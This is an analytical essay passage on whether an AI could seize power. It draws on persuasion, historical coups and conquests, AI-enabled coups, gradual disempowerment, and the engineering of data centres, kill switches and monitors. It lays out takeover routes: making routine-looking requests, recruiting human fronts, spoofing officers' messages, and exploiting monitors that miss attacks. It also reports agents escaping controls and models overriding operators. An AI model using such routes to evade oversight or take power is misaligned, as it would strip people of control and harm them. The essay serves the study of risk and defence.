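People can also decline to act on an argument they cannot refute. Cegłowski describes himself as an "incredibly persuadable person" who used to drive home convinced by late-night radio that a UFO was about to abduct him. He recommends taking what he calls the outside view. If people in funny robes come to the door with an ironclad case that a UFO will arrive in two years, a listener may be wholly convinced but should still take the robes into account. Alexander calls a stronger form of this habit "epistemic learned helplessness", which means distrusting your own sense of being convinced because you know that you are easily convinced.

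Cegłowski aims this advice at people who believe in superintelligence, but it would work just as well against a superintelligence trying to recruit someone. It works best when the request is outlandish. A guard who has resolved never to open a certain door for any reason can refuse without winning the debate about opening it. But people don't take the outside view of routine requests, such as ordinary invoices, so a sensible superintelligence would make requests of that kind.

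Davis adds that a master manipulator would need to understand well what people consider moral, because a system that seemed completely amoral would be at a great disadvantage in dealing with them. He infers that making such a machine moral should be easy. Bensinger replies, as Russell does to Brooks, that a system can understand a motive without sharing it. Davis's premise may be more useful than his conclusion, because it implies that a system's reputation matters. Grace describes a future in which very persuasive AI systems stay out of power mainly because everyone knows their goals. She also sees a constant risk in that future that people will be moved by claims that the systems are an oppressed minority and willingly give them power.

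### Friction

The Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the errors, breakdowns and resistance that make plans fail in practice. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), the writer Adam Elkus complains that in stories of AI takeover, only humans encounter friction. The AI in these stories depends on others for every physical act, but its plans run smoothly.

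Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's plan to invade Ukraine in 2022. Putin made the plan largely alone and in secret, and he needed to know which Ukrainians would collaborate and which would fight. Everyone who might have told him had a reason to say what he wanted to hear, so errors passed from informants to spies to senior officers and finally to Putin. A machine that paid strangers for information would have a similar problem, because some of them would make things up for the money. It could compare reports far more thoroughly than Putin did, and its own copies could report bad news without fear. But comparing reports only helps if some of them are true, and Elkus notes that fake users already generate a good deal of the internet's data by clicking on fake businesses.

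The bad plan did not remove Putin from power, either, and in May 2026 Patel still listed him among the world's most powerful people. Friction spoiled his attempt to conquer people who fought back, but the people already under his authority mostly kept obeying. Historical coups and conquests show the same difference between taking power and keeping it.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, American public health bodies could not get the public to comply with requests to wear masks, even though they had expert staff and a vast amount of information and were asking for something small. This is good evidence that knowledge and official standing don't produce universal compliance. It is weaker evidence about a conspiracy, which needs a limited number of people and can choose them. A mask campaign also has to be public, so its opponents can organise against it. The example would be much stronger evidence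 against a machine that needed most of the population to cooperate. It also suggests a difficulty for the defenders, because a government that couldn't get people to wear masks might not get them to switch off profitable software.

Elkus also cites Uber and Lyft drivers who together tricked the companies' software into raising prices. But the drivers kept working under the software they had tricked. Many human rulers have tolerated petty cheating by people who otherwise did their work, and a machine presumably could too.

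Elkus concedes that his objections don't "decisively refute" the takeover scenarios. He complains that in these stories human vanity and greed work only in the machine's favour, which is a fair criticism of the stories. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) makes a related objection to writers who treat advanced AI as a way to dissolve "the dross and cruft of human institutions". Such human and institutional friction makes a plan harder but not impossible, and people with ordinary intelligence do sometimes carry out large plans in spite of it.

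Elkus and Grace both add that the AI's targets would have AIs of their own. Grace expects better advertising to soon meet better resistance to advertising, and incredible virtual prosecutors to face incredible virtual defence lawyers. This would keep the two sides roughly even as long as the targets' AIs kept working for the targets.

### Numbers instead of genius

Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without superhuman powers of persuasion. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he supposes that AI systems are only about as capable as people and that, "for some weird reason", they coordinate to overthrow humanity. He then asks how many there would be.

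The answer comes from the difference between the cost of training a system and the cost of running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The calculation is then:

- 10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds of running time
- 10^16 seconds ÷ about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds in a year = about 300 million years

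Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computing to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve personnel in the American armed forces, and about 6% of the world's five billion working-age people. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and run more copies.

Several of the inputs look different now. Karnofsky took 2036 as the year of arrival. He relied on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and his training figure was about ten times its central estimate of the computing that would be available by then. Amodei's warning in September 2026 was about the following six to twelve months. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 below 10^27 operations, at least a thousand times less than Karnofsky's figure. If 10^27 were enough, the same division would give about 300,000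 copies for a year, which is still more than the number of people who work at Google. The computing needed to run each copy has become harder to state as a single number, because current models can reason at length before they answer, and a copy that reasons ten times as long needs about ten times as much. Longer reasoning would lower the number of copies, but the calculation also leaves out the large amount of hardware that AI companies now have for serving customers, which would raise it. Amodei's "country of geniuses" has millions of members, which falls between the two results.

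A force of 300,000 AI copies could do far less than one of 300 million, although neither would need to sleep. Grace focuses on the total amount of machine thinking. If all AI systems together are only slightly more capable than one von Neumann, they probably can't take over the world, but if they match a million human civilisations, they probably can. Only part of that total would be relevant, because most copies would be doing the jobs their owners gave them. O'Reilly also focuses on scale, arguing in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that they only touch on the risks of doing ordinary things in greater volume and at greater speed than ever before.

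Davis recommended an off switch that the machine can't block, if necessary one that sets off a small grenade inside it. Such a switch works only if someone knows where the machine is and is willing to press it. Karnofsky expects AI systems to look for human allies for this reason. They could deceive or threaten people, or promise them better treatment once the machines were in charge. The allies would then rent the property and servers, so that on paper everything belonged to humans. He also argues that the hoped-for balance of power between rival AI systems fails if the AIs coordinate with one another instead of with their owners. That conclusion follows, but such coordination is a large assumption, because the systems would have to agree on a common goal and keep the agreement secret from people who were reading their messages.

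### A plan that needs twenty people

How much a refusal matters depends on whether the machine can ask somebody else, and on what the person who refused does next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan needs 20 people in 20 different roles, and each person the machine approaches agrees with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If the machine can approach only one person per role, all 20 must agree, and the chance of that is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. This is a simple version of the sceptics' case, in which even a very persuasive machine almost always fails.

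If the machine can instead try up to three candidates for each role, all three refuse with probability 0.2^3, or 0.008, so it fills a given role 99.2% of the time. It fills all 20 with probability 0.992^20, or about 85%. The machine is no more persuasive than before, but it can now ask someone else when a person refuses, an option Hawking didn't have with his one cat.

People who refuse can also report the approach. Suppose that one report is enough to stop the plan and that each refuser reports with probability 0.1. A candidate then refuses and stays silent with probability 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. The machine fills a role without exposure with probability 0.8 × (1 + 0.18 + 0.18²), or about 0.97, and all 20 roles with probability 54%. If half of the refusers report, the chance of filling all 20 roles falls to 9%. The table also includes a case in which 95% of people agree, because the machine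 is more persuasive or chooses its candidates better.

| Chance that a refuser reports | 80% of people agree | 95% of people agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 59% |

More candidates would do little to help the machine in the bottom row. Even with an unlimited supply of them and 80% agreement, the 54% chance of success would rise only to 61%, and the 9% would hardly change, because each additional approach risks exposure. Needing fewer people would help a lot. A plan with five roles would succeed 55% of the time even if half of the refusers reported it.

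Real approaches would not be independent. One report might alert everyone else, or the authorities might overlook it among many other complaints. The 80% figure is also far too high for asking a stranger to commit treason and probably too low for asking a company to rent out server space at the normal price.

On these numbers, individual stubbornness, the cat's only defence, is weak protection when the machine can move on to the next person. The friction Elkus describes is stronger protection, especially if it includes people who talk to the police. So is people's ability, which Grace points out, to withhold jobs, rights and trust from machines. Both depend on people recognising what they are dealing with. Someone who knows that an AI is recruiting for a coup can report it, but a landlord who sees only a reliable tenant has nothing to report.

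## Historical evidence on how rulers gain and lose obedience

Every ruler in history has depended on other people to carry out orders, and many lost power when those people stopped. In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked why whole nations put up with a tyrant who has only two eyes, two hands and one body, and who would fall if they stopped serving him. He blamed habit and self-interest. He wrote that five or six people profit from being close to the tyrant, six hundred profit from those few, and six thousand from the six hundred, until a large part of the country has something to lose if the tyrant falls.

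The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent struggle on the same idea. In his view, a ruler's power comes from what other people supply, such as labour, skill, information, money and the willingness to punish anyone who disobeys. If enough of them stop, the ruler's orders are no longer carried out. This is often called the consent theory of power, although it counts obedience out of fear as consent.

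A tyrant can use force himself, but a machine like Colossus has no body and needs people for every physical act. If the theory is right, such a machine would be more fragile than any human ruler, provided that the people it depended on, such as power station workers, refused to obey. The theory is much less useful for predicting whether people would refuse, and La Boétie wrote his essay because they so rarely did.

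### Conquest by a few hundred men

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks history shows that a conqueror needs little to start with. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he describes three small European expeditions that defeated much larger opponents within a few years.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the emperor's palace and ruled the capital through him for a while. The city rose against the Spanish in 1520, and they lost many men fighting their way out. For the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so at most about one in 80 of his soldiers was Spanish.

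Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor at a meeting and gave orders through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, sometimes from opponents with more cannons.

Kokotajlo accepts that the Europeans had better weapons but doubts that weapons alone explain their conquests, because 500 local warriors with the same equipment would probably not have taken over Mexico. He thinks the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports along the African coast, while the rulers they met had never dealt with anyone like them. Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he arrived, but he soon learned who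 hated the Aztecs and offered to fight beside them. After the war, the Spanish broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

An AI in the same position would need about the same advantage in cunning over its opponents that Cortés had, but not unlimited powers of persuasion. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, then find that the advisers are in charge. Such takeovers are compatible with the consent theory, since the conquistadors depended on local obedience as much as the emperors had and succeeded by redirecting it.

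The researcher Matthew Barnett raised the main objection in the comments, arguing that Old World diseases were mostly responsible for the Europeans' success. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off a civil war. Barnett added that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo replied that even an empire that had lost 90% of its strength would have been far stronger than Pizarro's 168 men. Barnett thinks an empire in which most people have died has lost its chain of command and can hardly act as an empire.

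Barnett's objection seems right about Peru but is weaker elsewhere. Cortés had captured the Aztec emperor and allied with the Tlaxcalans, his most important partners, before smallpox reached the Aztecs, and no plague helped Albuquerque. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat about "times of chaos", then withdrew it after reading three history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he repeated that the reading had not changed his overall opinion.

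He may still underrate the weapons. European infantry took centuries to learn how to stop a charge of heavy cavalry, and the Incas had never seen a horse. He also gives little weight to the systems of officials, tribute and obedience that the Aztecs and Incas had already built, which anyone who held the ruler captive could use. Even this worked only for a time. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet, escaped and destroyed four columns of their reinforcements, and the Spanish did not fully control the region until 1572.

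The three cases are also less independent than they look, since Pizarro probably learned from Cortés. The conquerors wrote many of the sources, and Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts recast the conquest as a just war. The conquerors may have exaggerated their own cunning too.

An AI would differ most from past conquerors at the start. Pizarro's 168 men could seize an emperor themselves, but software would first have to recruit people, without the fear that armed men on horseback inspire. Once it had some recruits, the comparison would be closer. Robert Clive of the East India Company won the battle of Plassey in 1757 largely because he had persuaded the enemy's commander, Mir Jafar, to change sides. Mir Jafar thought he was using the company to become ruler of Bengal, not handing Bengal to a foreign company. He did rule for a while, but the company later gained the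 right to collect Bengal's taxes.

### Berlin, March 1920

The best-known case supporting the consent theory is the Kapp Putsch, an attempt by soldiers and nationalists to overthrow Germany's new republic. Early on 13 March 1920, a naval brigade of 5,000 to 6,000 men marched into Berlin. The defence minister asked his generals to resist, and almost all of them refused to let German troops fire on German troops. The president and most of his ministers fled, leaving behind a call for a general strike. Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant from East Prussia, moved into the Chancellery and declared himself chancellor.

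In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*, Brecht (1966) describes the morning of the putsch from inside the Chancellery, where he was a senior official. He remembered how bare the decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked without an official stamp, so he put the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat pockets. A man then came in with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked whether he would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht answered that he knew only the constitutional chancellor and had sworn to uphold the constitution, and he walked out with the stamps.

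The strike spread across the country and involved up to 12 million workers. Berlin lost its gas, water and electricity, the newspapers stopped, and Kapp's military units had to communicate by courier. According to GHDI, an online collection of documents on German history, the central bank also refused to pay the rebels. The rebels threatened strikers with the death penalty, but the strikers stayed out, and Kapp gave up on 17 March.

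Brecht credits the collapse of Kapp's putsch equally to the workers, the loyalty of most of the top ministry officials, and the shallowness of the whole venture. Sharp quotes the historian Erich Eyck, who also names the strike and the senior civil servants. Brecht was a senior civil servant describing his own colleagues some 45 years later, so his account may flatter them. Many high officials waited to see who would win, and in the eastern provinces they accepted Kapp. He fell even though not every official refused to obey him. The shallowness of the venture also matters, since a better-prepared group might have brought its own bankers and engineers.

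Kapp had been able to enter Berlin partly because soldiers refused to fire on his troops. People in uniform are reluctant to shoot at comrades, whichever side they are on. They would have no such sympathy for a machine, so it would be easier to resist in that respect, unless it acted through human soldiers.

Brecht also compares 1920 with what happened twelve or thirteen years later. Most officials sided with the constitutional president both times. In 1920 this meant defying Kapp, but when President Hindenburg appointed Papen and then Hitler as chancellor, it meant serving them. So the officials who saved the republic from an illegal takeover offered little protection against a legal one. This is probably the episode's most useful lesson for AI. Kapp arrived with hand grenades and asked people to switch allegiance, but an AI system that gradually received its authority from governments and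 companies entitled to grant it would never have to ask people to do that.

### Backing the expected winner

Brecht acted on principle, but most people caught up in a coup may care more about who will win. Naunihal Singh's 2014 book *Seizing Power* examines 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and draws on long interviews with participants, many of them officers in Ghana. Orbach's (2017) review, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, explains that most of these officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. They joined the side they thought would win, for their own sake and their soldiers'. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses how hard it is to judge the likely winner during a coup, and how dangerous a mistake can be.

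Singh calls this a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will choose. A made-up example shows how it works. Suppose an officer values ending up on the winning side at 10 points and on the losing side at 0, and gets 2 extra points for standing by the government, which he prefers. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, then:

- joining the coup is worth 10*p*
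- staying loyal is worth 10(1 − *p*) + 2

He joins if *p* is above 0.6. A colleague who prefers the rebels by the same amount joins if *p* is above 0.4. Their politics therefore affect whether they join only if they put the coup's chances between 40% and 60%.

This is why rebels rush to the radio station. Singh advises them to announce that they have already won rather than air their grievances, because officers who believe the announcement will obey them and so make it true. Defenders can use the same tactic. During the Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but his side spread reports that troops were deserting the plotters. The plotters came to doubt that anyone would obey them and called off their attack on the parliament.

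For an AI that has no soldiers, Yeltsin's defeat of the Soviet coup in 1991 is a more encouraging precedent than Cortés's expedition to Mexico in 1519. If the AI controlled the messages that officers received, it could tell each of them that all the others had joined. But Yeltsin was the elected president of Russia, and people already thought he could win. An officer who heard that an AI was taking over would first have to believe that this was possible, so the AI would probably do better to spread its reports on behalf of a general.

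Orbach, a historian of failed coups, accepts the coordination theory but objects that Singh's sample starts too late, in 1950, and that seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. The sample therefore omits the Kapp Putsch and two coups that Orbach has studied. In July 1944, German plotters and their enemies both believed that the army would not turn on Hitler while he lived, and support for the coup collapsed once the radio announced that he had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel officers seemed to be gaining ground until the emperor, whom they considered divine, ordered the army to crush them. In the example above, officers like these would value loyalty at 10 points or more, and no estimate of the coup's chances would move them.

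Singh also concluded that street protests are unlikely to stop a coup. The failed 2016 coup in Turkey fits his account poorly. The rebels seized a television station, as he recommends, but President Erdoğan addressed the nation through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach infers that nobody can now monopolise the news in a modern country. That is true of rebels with a few tanks but less certain of an attacker who controls the phone network, although people would at least know something was wrong if every phone in the country suddenly failed.

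### How often mass resistance works

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tried to measure how often popular refusal succeeds. Their original study covered 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found the nonviolent ones far more successful, according to Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extends the count through 2019, to 565 finished campaigns to overthrow a government or win territorial independence. A campaign counts as a success if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak.

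| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failure, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Success since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

Chenoweth's explanation is close to Sharp's. Nonviolent movements attract more people from more parts of society, so they are more likely to include the relatives, customers and colleagues of those who keep the government running. Police then refuse to shoot, as in Serbia in 2000, or business owners and unions stop cooperating. Nonviolent movements still succeed more often than violent ones after allowing for the type of regime, its military strength and how harshly it responds. But popularity may explain some of the difference, since a cause that millions already support can hold large protests and has less need of guns.

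One possible cause of the decline since 2010 is that governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. Chenoweth thinks changes in the movements themselves matter more. The average campaign of the 1990s involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3% since 2010, and recent movements rely on demonstrations, whereas earlier ones also organised strikes. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports a higher failure rate since 2010, about 90%, but counts only mass movements demanding democracy.

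Which explanation is right matters for resistance to a machine. Movements can improve if the problem is that they have become worse at organising, but if governments have become better at suppressing them, software that reads everyone's messages would make resistance harder. Either way, the rulers in these contests still needed most of the people opposing them, and they often won even when movements were most successful.

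### Rulers who no longer need people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the strongest reply to this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that refusal has protected people only because rulers needed their cooperation. A president who wants to abolish elections has to find soldiers to arrest the opposition and officials to run the country afterwards, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do that work, the president would need only the systems' loyalty. The paper is about a small group of people, rather than an AI, seizing power, and it describes three dangers: leaders could replace staff with systems that obey them alone, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

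Today's software could have written Kapp's decrees, forged a stamp and drafted the next day's newspapers, but it could not have kept Berlin's water running if the engineers had walked out. The argument that machines could replace the people a ruler relies on is therefore already quite strong for clerks. For soldiers and engineers, it depends on how quickly anyone could build machines to do their work. Until then, plotters would still need soldiers and engineers to cooperate.

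Anyone who seizes a country with AI also has to rely on it completely, because there are no longer enough human followers to check what it does. The AI will hand over the country as instructed only if its developers were very good at making it obey. Otherwise, the plotters may have helped the AI take power for itself. This risk makes an AI-enabled coup less attractive to a careful plotter, but it gives everyone else little reassurance.

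Davidson and his co-authors think machines need not be more obedient than soldiers. They recommend that developers train systems to refuse to help with a coup and have outsiders check for hidden loyalties. Such a refusal could be more reliable than Brecht's because every copy would refuse, but it could also fail in every copy at once. But in the laboratory tests described earlier, several models overrode their operators, apparently on principle, so developers would have to teach a system to disobey an illegal order without teaching it to disobey whenever it disagrees.

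*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states look after their citizens largely because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly to get educated workers and motivated armies. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its secret police. As AI takes over this work, states lose their main incentive to look after their citizens, even if nobody plots to seize power or intends any harm, and elections continue.

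The closest real parallel to a government that lived on taxes from AI companies is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue or similar income. Such a state can do without its citizens' taxes and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and its people tend to have less say. People might also have less say under a government funded by AI companies.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to the economy. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies make what people want mainly because people have wages to spend. If wages disappeared, people might still live comfortably on investments or welfare but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In a worse version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities. Firms and governments that refused to automate would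 fall behind those that automated, so each step toward automation could be sensible for whoever took it.

The rentier comparison is suggestive but has exceptions. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Most pensioners in rich countries neither work nor fight, yet governments court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes count only as long as somebody enforces the result, and that the enforcers so far have been people who had a reason to care about pensioners, since they had parents of their own. These cases still suggest that established institutions can outlast the need that created them, at least for some decades.

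Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that *Gradual Disempowerment* shows society sliding towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". The feedback it describes nearly always makes matters worse, whereas rapid technological change has usually provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička expects political blocs to form for and against AI, and the outcome to differ between America, Europe and China. He thinks fear of advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

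Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to stay passive. Kulveit and colleagues also expect some resistance, but they argue that it will get harder, because companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on politics and AI will help the police stop unrest early. Jedlička's examples don't settle the matter. The loom-breakers had little lasting effect, as he admits. The Hollywood writers could strike because the studios still needed their scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of dependence to disappear. Jedlička's argument is strongest on timing, since people who object while employers and armies still depend on them have a great deal of power.

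### Human hands

Every ruler and rival in these cases was human and needed other people. Historical evidence cannot show what happens to obedience when a ruler needs nobody, because there has never been such a ruler. The 51% success rate for nonviolent campaigns is therefore not an estimate of the chance of defeating a machine, since those campaigns opposed governments that could be hurt by a strike at the waterworks.

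History is a better guide to how people would respond to an AI than to how the AI would act, because the people would be much like those in past cases. They would still watch what their neighbours did, respect orders that looked official, and underestimate strangers who offered to help them against an old enemy. These habits would matter most while the AI still needed people, and some of them would help it. An AI that seized power openly, as Kapp did in 1920, would probably face a general strike. One with a lawful appointment, a human spokesman and a reputation for winning would have most of what made officials obey Hitler in 1933.

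## Engineering studies of whether software could run the physical world

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks a rogue AI would have the same weakness as Kapp, who needed other people to keep the water and electricity running. In *Why I'm not worried about AI taking over the world* (2023), published in his newsletter Understanding AI, he wrote that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of these. Few if any robots could repair an overhead power line, drive a delivery truck or replace a failing server. The AI would therefore lack self-sufficiency, the ability to keep its own power and hardware running without human labour.

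Karnofsky argues that AI copies could win by sheer numbers, but Lee doesn't accept that they could build enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. Even an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers, he says, couldn't just hire people and build factories for killer robots. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. The workers would figure out what they were making, and some of them would tell the government. On a deserted Pacific island, the AI would have to build a port and an airport first, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could produce a lot of small arms, but not the heavy equipment that a global war requires. Lee admits that a superintelligence might think of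 something he can't.

This is a good argument against a secret robot army but a weaker one against robots that everybody knows about. A company that applies today for a permit to build humanoid robots is one of many, and it can honestly tell the permit office that they have an ordinary purpose. Lee accepts that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure, which he considers more promising than trying to prevent anyone from ever creating a hostile AI.

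### What keeps a data centre running

A data centre needs electricity, cooling, a network connection, and technicians with spare parts. How long it can run without people depends on which of these fails first.

The chips themselves would last fairly well. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors, or about one every three hours. Faulty processors caused 148 of them and faulty processor memory another 72. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, 1.3% of the chips would have been lost in 54 days, or about 9% a year. At that rate, about half would still work after seven years. The real loss is probably lower because a restart clears many such faults. However, one broken switch or pump can stop many working chips.

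Electricity would run out much sooner, so a typical data centre would last only days without people. The grid needs people to supply the power stations, balance supply against demand and repair lines after storms. If everybody disappeared, most of it would probably go dark within days and nearly all of it within a few weeks. Backup batteries typically run a data centre for minutes, and diesel generators for a day or two before somebody has to bring more fuel. Densely packed AI chips also overheat within minutes if the cooling pumps stop.

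People are unlikely to disappear, however, and they keep the grid running for their own homes and hospitals. As long as they do, an AI doesn't need the loyalty of power station engineers. Berlin's strikers went without gas and water for only a few days, but a strike against an AI that had spread through the world's computers might have to last much longer. Cutting the power to one data centre would cause far less hardship, but somebody would have to know which one to cut off.

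### Finding the off switch

Davis recommended an off switch that the machine can't block. He also recommended that the programs with great physical power, such as those controlling the power grid or nuclear weapons, be conventional ones whose behaviour people understand very well. He thought protecting them from sabotage by AI would not be very different from protecting them from human sabotage, which their operators have to do anyway. It would be harder if the AI were much better at sabotage than people, but conventional programs would at least have no aims of their own.

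The off switch has turned out to be less simple than Davis expected. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the strongest systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop them. Companies are trying to detect dangerous behaviour early and cut off the resources the system needs. After some of its agents escaped their intended controls, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into another company's systems.

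Such a switch works only if the monitor detects the problem. Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of them every time, caught 12 only sometimes, and missed 20 every time, any one of which might be enough for a real attacker.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a different kind of switch, in which AI chips would stop running unless people kept renewing their licences. Nobody would have to notice an attack in time, because a stolen or hidden chip would eventually stop by itself. But existing versions need protection against sophisticated tampering, and every country with advanced chips would have to join in. The switch also wouldn't stop an AI that people trusted, because they would keep renewing the licences.

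### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, assumed that an AI was trying to exterminate humanity and asked whether it could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who did the work with two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI to wipe out, and they tried to prove themselves wrong by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

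Nuclear weapons probably wouldn't kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few to irradiate all the farmland. The team found disease a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species, but the team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone. The AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. Far more powerful greenhouse gases could make even those uninhabitable, but the AI would have to get a few hundred megatons of them made without international monitors stopping it.

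The team concluded that an AI would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep going without people to support it, because finishing off the survivors would take further work after society had collapsed.

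The last two are close to Lee's objection. Vermeer treats them as serious obstacles, but he thinks somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The Sociable's account of the full report stresses that people could also help an AI cause considerable devastation by programming it to do so and giving it access to critical systems and the authority to make decisions.

Extinction is a much stricter test than takeover. If 800,000 people survived in scattered villages, the AI would have failed by RAND's standard, but humans would no longer govern the world. The finding that extinction is very hard is therefore only mildly reassuring about lesser disasters.

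The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the study gets the order wrong, because an AI could take control first and cause extinction afterwards. It could then order some people to kill others, or get a few of them to make weapons under a false pretext, and it could take as long as it liked. Historical genocides show how many people a government can kill with simple technology. This is a fair reply about extinction, but it assumes that the AI has already taken control, which is the step Lee doubts.

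### The cost of stopping it

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three ways the United States could respond quickly and by itself if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world, and found none of them reliable.

The most violent option was to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which induces damaging voltages in wires and the electronics connected to them. The pulse is strong only over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. A metal-clad building without windows cuts the field to about a tenth, so the data centres might survive while the power grid around them failed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear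 war and retaliate with their own weapons. Vermeer points out that if the AI had shielded robots or backups, the attack could hurt people more than the AI.

Shutting down the internet would do less damage, but it is difficult because the network has no centre. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If all the servers stopped, most lookups would fail after about a day, once the temporary copies on other computers expired. Most people could then no longer use the internet, but an AI could store the numerical addresses and connect without lookups. Physical disconnection would work better in principle, but there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, which carry almost all traffic between continents, as well as satellites, private links and over 1,000 exchange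 points. Closing the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and the main cable routes might disrupt most traffic without ending it.

Finance, traffic control, public safety and much of industry would suffer at once, and the AI would still be there. People would then have to hunt it down without the internet, which they would normally use to coordinate the effort.

Vermeer's third option is to use other software against the rogue AI. He describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, and hunter-killer programs that would find the AI and delete it. He thinks these are more likely to work than the first two options, partly because defenders could run a hunter-killer in whole data centres while the rogue AI had to rely on stolen machines. But the hunter-killer might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too.

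These results support the pessimists less than they seem to. Vermeer assumed an AI that could already survive without human maintainers, and he left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Where people can identify specific targets, he expects such measures to do less damage than a pulse. His study is good evidence that people would have poor options if they acted very late, but it barely addresses how an AI would reach that stage.

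*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises, in each of which 10 to 16 people played senior American security officials facing a huge cyberattack by an unknown attacker. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's infrastructure. Many players thought an effective response might by then be almost impossible. They wanted secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan written in advance. Their choice of response also depended heavily on whom they blamed, because the right response to China would be wrong for a rogue AI. An AI could gain time from this confusion about the attacker without fighting anyone.

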